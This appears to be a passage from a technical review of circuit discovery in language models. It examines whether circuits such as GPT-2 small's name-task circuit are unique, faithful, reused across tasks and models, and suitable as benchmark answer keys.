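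| Faithfulness target | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary model, raising the target from 85% to 95% enlarges the circuit from about 3% of the edges to about half. The target also determines which model seems to have the simpler mechanism. The counts are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, and a better search method might find smaller circuits. Still, a claim that a small circuit performs the name task needs to state the target, because a small circuit at 85% may leave out many weak contributions.

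### What the accounts still get right

None of these tests shows that the main heads in the name circuit do something different from what the original study claimed. The interaction effects mostly support the study's labels. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found similar patterns within most of the named groups, although the original study had not used interactions to define them. In all 36 pairs, ablating an S-inhibition head also reduced the effect of the previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head it was paired with, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads pass on those heads' information.

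The account also predicts the effect of intervening on the model's mistakes, because it holds that S-inhibition heads determine which name the name movers copy. When Zhang and colleagues fed the altered signal from the extended circuit's S-inhibition heads to the original circuit's name movers, the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. It already contained the components that produce most of these mistakes, but lacked the inputs that trigger them.

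Partial circuits can be informative in larger models too. Gao and Gao compared the 79 heads from their lookup circuit with a random set of about the same size. With arbitrary labels and resample ablation, keeping only the 79 heads lowered the margin by 0.28, while keeping only the random set lowered it by 0.65, almost as much as keeping no heads (0.69).

The label "backup" has the weakest support. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect on the answer whether or not the name movers were ablated. Head 10.2 fits the label better, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the ablation.

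## Whether circuits are unique and whether they are reused

Two circuits can be the same in at least three senses. They may share *components*, such as heads, MLPs or edges. They may share a *function*, so that either can replace the other. Or they may share an *algorithm*, reaching the answer through the same steps. Comparing the edges that two searches return is therefore not enough to tell whether the model works in one way or two.

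Different components, such as two name movers, can perform the same step. A single MLP may also contribute to both addition and the name task while doing unrelated things in each, so two circuits that share a component don't necessarily use it for the same function.

Researchers usually measure shared components with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. To measure shared function, researchers use a *transfer* test, in which they find a circuit on one set of prompts and run it on another. No single number measures whether two circuits share an algorithm, so researchers need evidence about what each part does.

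### Different edges, equal performance

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different edges imply different computations. Each prompt was a list of unrelated words: five words, a target, ten fillers, and the first five words again. The model then had to repeat the target, as an induction head would. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, based on how often words occur in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

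Circuits in all five models did about as well on prompts from another search as on their own, though their edges showed some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common ones. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation was unrelated to frequency. Only 21 to 27% of that model's edges recurred in all three searches on the same band.

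The researchers then took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in that condition and by 73 points in the others. The added edges evidently provide something needed in all five conditions.

The size of the common core depends on how strictly one defines it. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but 14% in the largest. Edges found in three or more conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring all five conditions excludes an edge whenever one search picks a substitute, so the looser core is probably a better guide to what the circuits share.

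A permissive test can make the strict core look more complete than it is. Keeping all outgoing connections from the core's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised its accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other. Because the tests detected this difference, the result on word frequency is more convincing.

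In another experiment, swapping the last token's residual stream between prompts from different bands transferred the target as reliably as swapping it within a band. This is weaker evidence, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, and the looser core recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. These findings are good evidence that circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. They don't show that all prompts for a task use the same mechanism, because changing how common the words are doesn't change the structure of the problem. The circuits also don't distinguish token positions or features within a component, so they could miss differences in how the model treats rare words.

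### Nearly separate subgraphs for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for circuits with little in common. Their method learns which edges of GPT-2 small to keep while setting all the others to zero. After the first search, it adds a penalty for reusing edges:

loss = task error + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap with earlier subgraphs

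On the name task, this produced two subgraphs with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The subgraphs from 20 searches contained 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in every subgraph. Pairs of subgraphs for the docstring task and several grammar tasks also overlapped very little.

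Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active during normal operation. Their own completeness test is hard to reconcile with this. When they removed the first subgraph, 93% of the second one's edges remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing. If the second subgraph were an independent mechanism, the model should still have answered correctly. Perhaps the few shared edges are essential, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

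The smallest subgraph found has three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from 10.7 to the output. It got 86.7% of name prompts right. This is surprising because 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally makes the right name less likely.

A likely explanation is that the head gets no input to its queries and keys, so it attends to all tokens about equally. It would then suppress each name according to how often it occurs, and "John" occurs twice. If so, the subgraph solves the task with a different algorithm from the intact model's.

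The searches also had a lot of freedom because the subgraphs only had to give the right answer. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits for the name task had a Jaccard index of 0.340 when circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, and 0.064 when they only had to do the task. This may explain part of the disagreement with Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits had to match the whole distribution. Both groups agree that a single search doesn't identify a unique set of edges. With ACDC, even changing the order in which the algorithm tries the heads within a layer changed the name circuit.

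### One task, several kinds of prompt

Changing the form of a prompt can affect more than which edges a search selects. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task. When a head attends strongly to a token, their method looks for the signals from earlier components that caused it to do so. They then grouped the circuits by the similarity of both their edges and the signals those edges carry.

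In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they clustered mainly by the wording of the sentence.

The two clusters in GPT-2 small use many of the same components, including name mover 9.9, but 9.9 receives very different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads tag "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which makes 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the signals concern repeated or parallel structure more generally. This supports Ge and colleagues' suggestion that name order determines which mechanism the model uses.

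The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote the descriptions from examples of text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that passed a statistical test. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

Clusters alone don't show whether one circuit could replace another. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 32 variants of four tasks, with changes such as adding a third person to the name task or altering the syntax. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

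One-way transfer is hard to interpret because the first mechanism may include the second, or the two may only overlap. Since the circuits in each comparison had the same number of edges, a harder variant may also have needed more edges than the other circuit could provide. The Jaccard index didn't help tell these cases apart, as its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

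Binding gave a clearer pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first entity in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for positions further apart also overlapped less. This fits the finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models rely on different mechanisms at different positions in a list.

A search can also merge unrelated mechanisms without this showing in the score. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems and binding questions in one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness.

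| Circuit found on | Addition | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Almost all its edges come from one or both of the single-task circuits, so it seems to contain two mechanisms side by side. The same could happen when a dataset for the name task includes both name orders. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for a circuit, although they treat the groups only as hypotheses.

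### The name circuit on prompts that repeat both names

According to the original account, the model drops the name that occurs twice. To challenge this, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also repeated the correct name, Mary. Like Wang and colleagues, they added a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the clause about John's gift. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times.

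| Prompt | Logit difference, GPT-2 small | Logit difference, original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The test's ablation gives the circuit an unfair advantage, making it seem to generalise better than the full model. The circuit specifies that the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", so the ablation removes duplicate-token information from every other position. The circuit then detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the later "Mary" and the second "John", whereas in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

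New searches on the altered prompts give better evidence of reuse. They found all the heads of the original circuit, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The new circuits differed only in their extra edges from the added tokens. GPT-2 small therefore seems to use the same heads on these prompts, but the rule of dropping the repeated name does not fully describe what they do.

### Shared parts in different tasks

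Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared GPT-2 medium's circuits for the name task and a task about coloured objects. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model may use a general procedure in both tasks for choosing an item from the prompt and copying it. It could also be that most tasks need many of these heads.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to separate these possibilities by including tasks with little in common, such as addition, Boolean logic, the name task and science questions. They found circuits in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using either whole heads and MLPs or single MLP neurons as the parts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured

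specificity gap = accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit − average accuracy lost from removing the other tasks' circuits

A gap near zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on the circuits for other tasks. The table shows the results of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

| Parts of the circuit | Specificity gap | Typical share of one prompt's circuit that is common to the task |
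|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 3.9% |

In the last column, a part counts as common to the task if it appears in the circuits for at least half the prompts. Circuits made of whole components are consistent from prompt to prompt but are not very specific to the task. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but most of their neurons change from prompt to prompt. An initial test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

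The overlap seems to come mainly from the MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Zeroing an entire MLP removes everything it does, so damage to an unrelated task is not surprising. Merullo and colleagues' 78% figure counts only attention heads, so these results weaken the case for a shared algorithm but do not refute it. Settling the question would require evidence that the shared heads perform the same steps in both tasks.

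The search method can affect which components are found more than the task does. Li and Subramani also used *relevance patching*, which scores components differently. On average, the two methods' component circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. High overlap between tasks may therefore partly reflect which components a method tends to select.

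Different languages can also share components while using them in different ways. Franco and colleagues tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits shared components and grouped first by name order, then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although there were only six pairs of languages to compare.

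### The same task in other models

A head number identifies a head only within its own model, so comparisons between models have to look at roles. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits, including the one for the name task, through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the result as stable algorithms carried out by changing components. The leading agreement heads in Pythia changed in much the same way.

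*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found larger differences between model families. For each class of head in the name circuit, Xu selected heads with similar attention patterns and ablated them as a group. This was done in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts on which the right name was the top prediction.

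| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Resembling name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Resembling S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. This is evidence that a recipe based on GPT-2 small can't be used to predict which heads matter most in another model. It doesn't prove that the models use three different algorithms, because groups that look irrelevant in the table can still contribute to the answer. Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small also did little damage, because other heads compensated. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that resemble name movers together with those that resemble S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that resemble S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from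 3.95 to 0.95 without making the top prediction worse.

The exact figures also need checking, because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar prompts. The difference may come from how Xu built or scored the prompts.

### Motifs that recur

Small patterns of computation seem to recur more reliably than whole circuits. In the word-copying task, for example, previous-token heads were concentrated in the strict common core. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target word were in that core. The table compares the evidence for six such patterns.

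| Motif | Studies that show it | How far it holds beyond one model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the attended position | Elhage and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Bayat Makou and colleagues | Well confirmed, in small and large models from several families |
| Inhibition, which steers attention away from a wrong answer | Wang and colleagues; Xu | Tentative: heads with similar attention patterns matter in three other models, but this comes from a single preprint |
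| Suppression of the likely answer | McDougall and colleagues; Gao and Gao | Partial: Qwen3-4B has heads with a similar effect, but the detailed account covers one head in GPT-2 small |
| Backup after damage | Wang and colleagues; McGrath and colleagues; Rushing and Nanda | Self-repair is well confirmed; the case for dedicated backup heads rests on GPT-2 small and is disputed |
| Storage at intermediate tokens | Tigges and colleagues, on sentiment; Gao and Gao, on labels | Fairly good for labels, in three models; mixed for punctuation |
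| Position tags | Feng and Steinhardt; Dai and colleagues; Gur-Arieh and colleagues; Franco and colleagues | Well confirmed for short lists in several families; weaker in the middle of long lists |

These ratings concern the motif, not its details. For instance, position tags in GPT-2 small may distinguish only the first and second of two names, while the Llama models arrange seven boxes in order along one direction. Copying is also such a general operation that finding it in two models reveals little about how they select what to copy.

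### Published circuits as answer keys

Researchers use the year circuit and others to score new search methods. Franco and colleagues, for example, compared their results with reference circuits for the name, year and pronoun tasks. If circuits are not unique, such scores penalise equally good alternatives, and they also reward a method for reproducing unnecessary edges.

Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks built from compiled models and benchmarks that reward the smallest circuit both favour a single answer. The objection is weaker for compiled models, because researchers know the program the model runs. But a method that recovers such a program may still perform poorly on a trained model because of the trained model's redundancy.

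Transfer tests avoid part of the problem because they compare what circuits do instead of which edges they contain. Repeating a search and keeping the edges that most runs select also helps, and in the word-copying task it raised the common core's accuracy by about five percentage points.

An answer key has another weakness if a language model runs the search. The heads in the name circuit have been public since 2022, and many later papers discuss them. The list is probably in a newer model's training data, so the model could reproduce it and each head's role without analysing GPT-2 small, and a high score would be evidence of memory as much as of skill. A fairer test would use a behaviour or a model with no published circuit, and check the search's findings with interventions.
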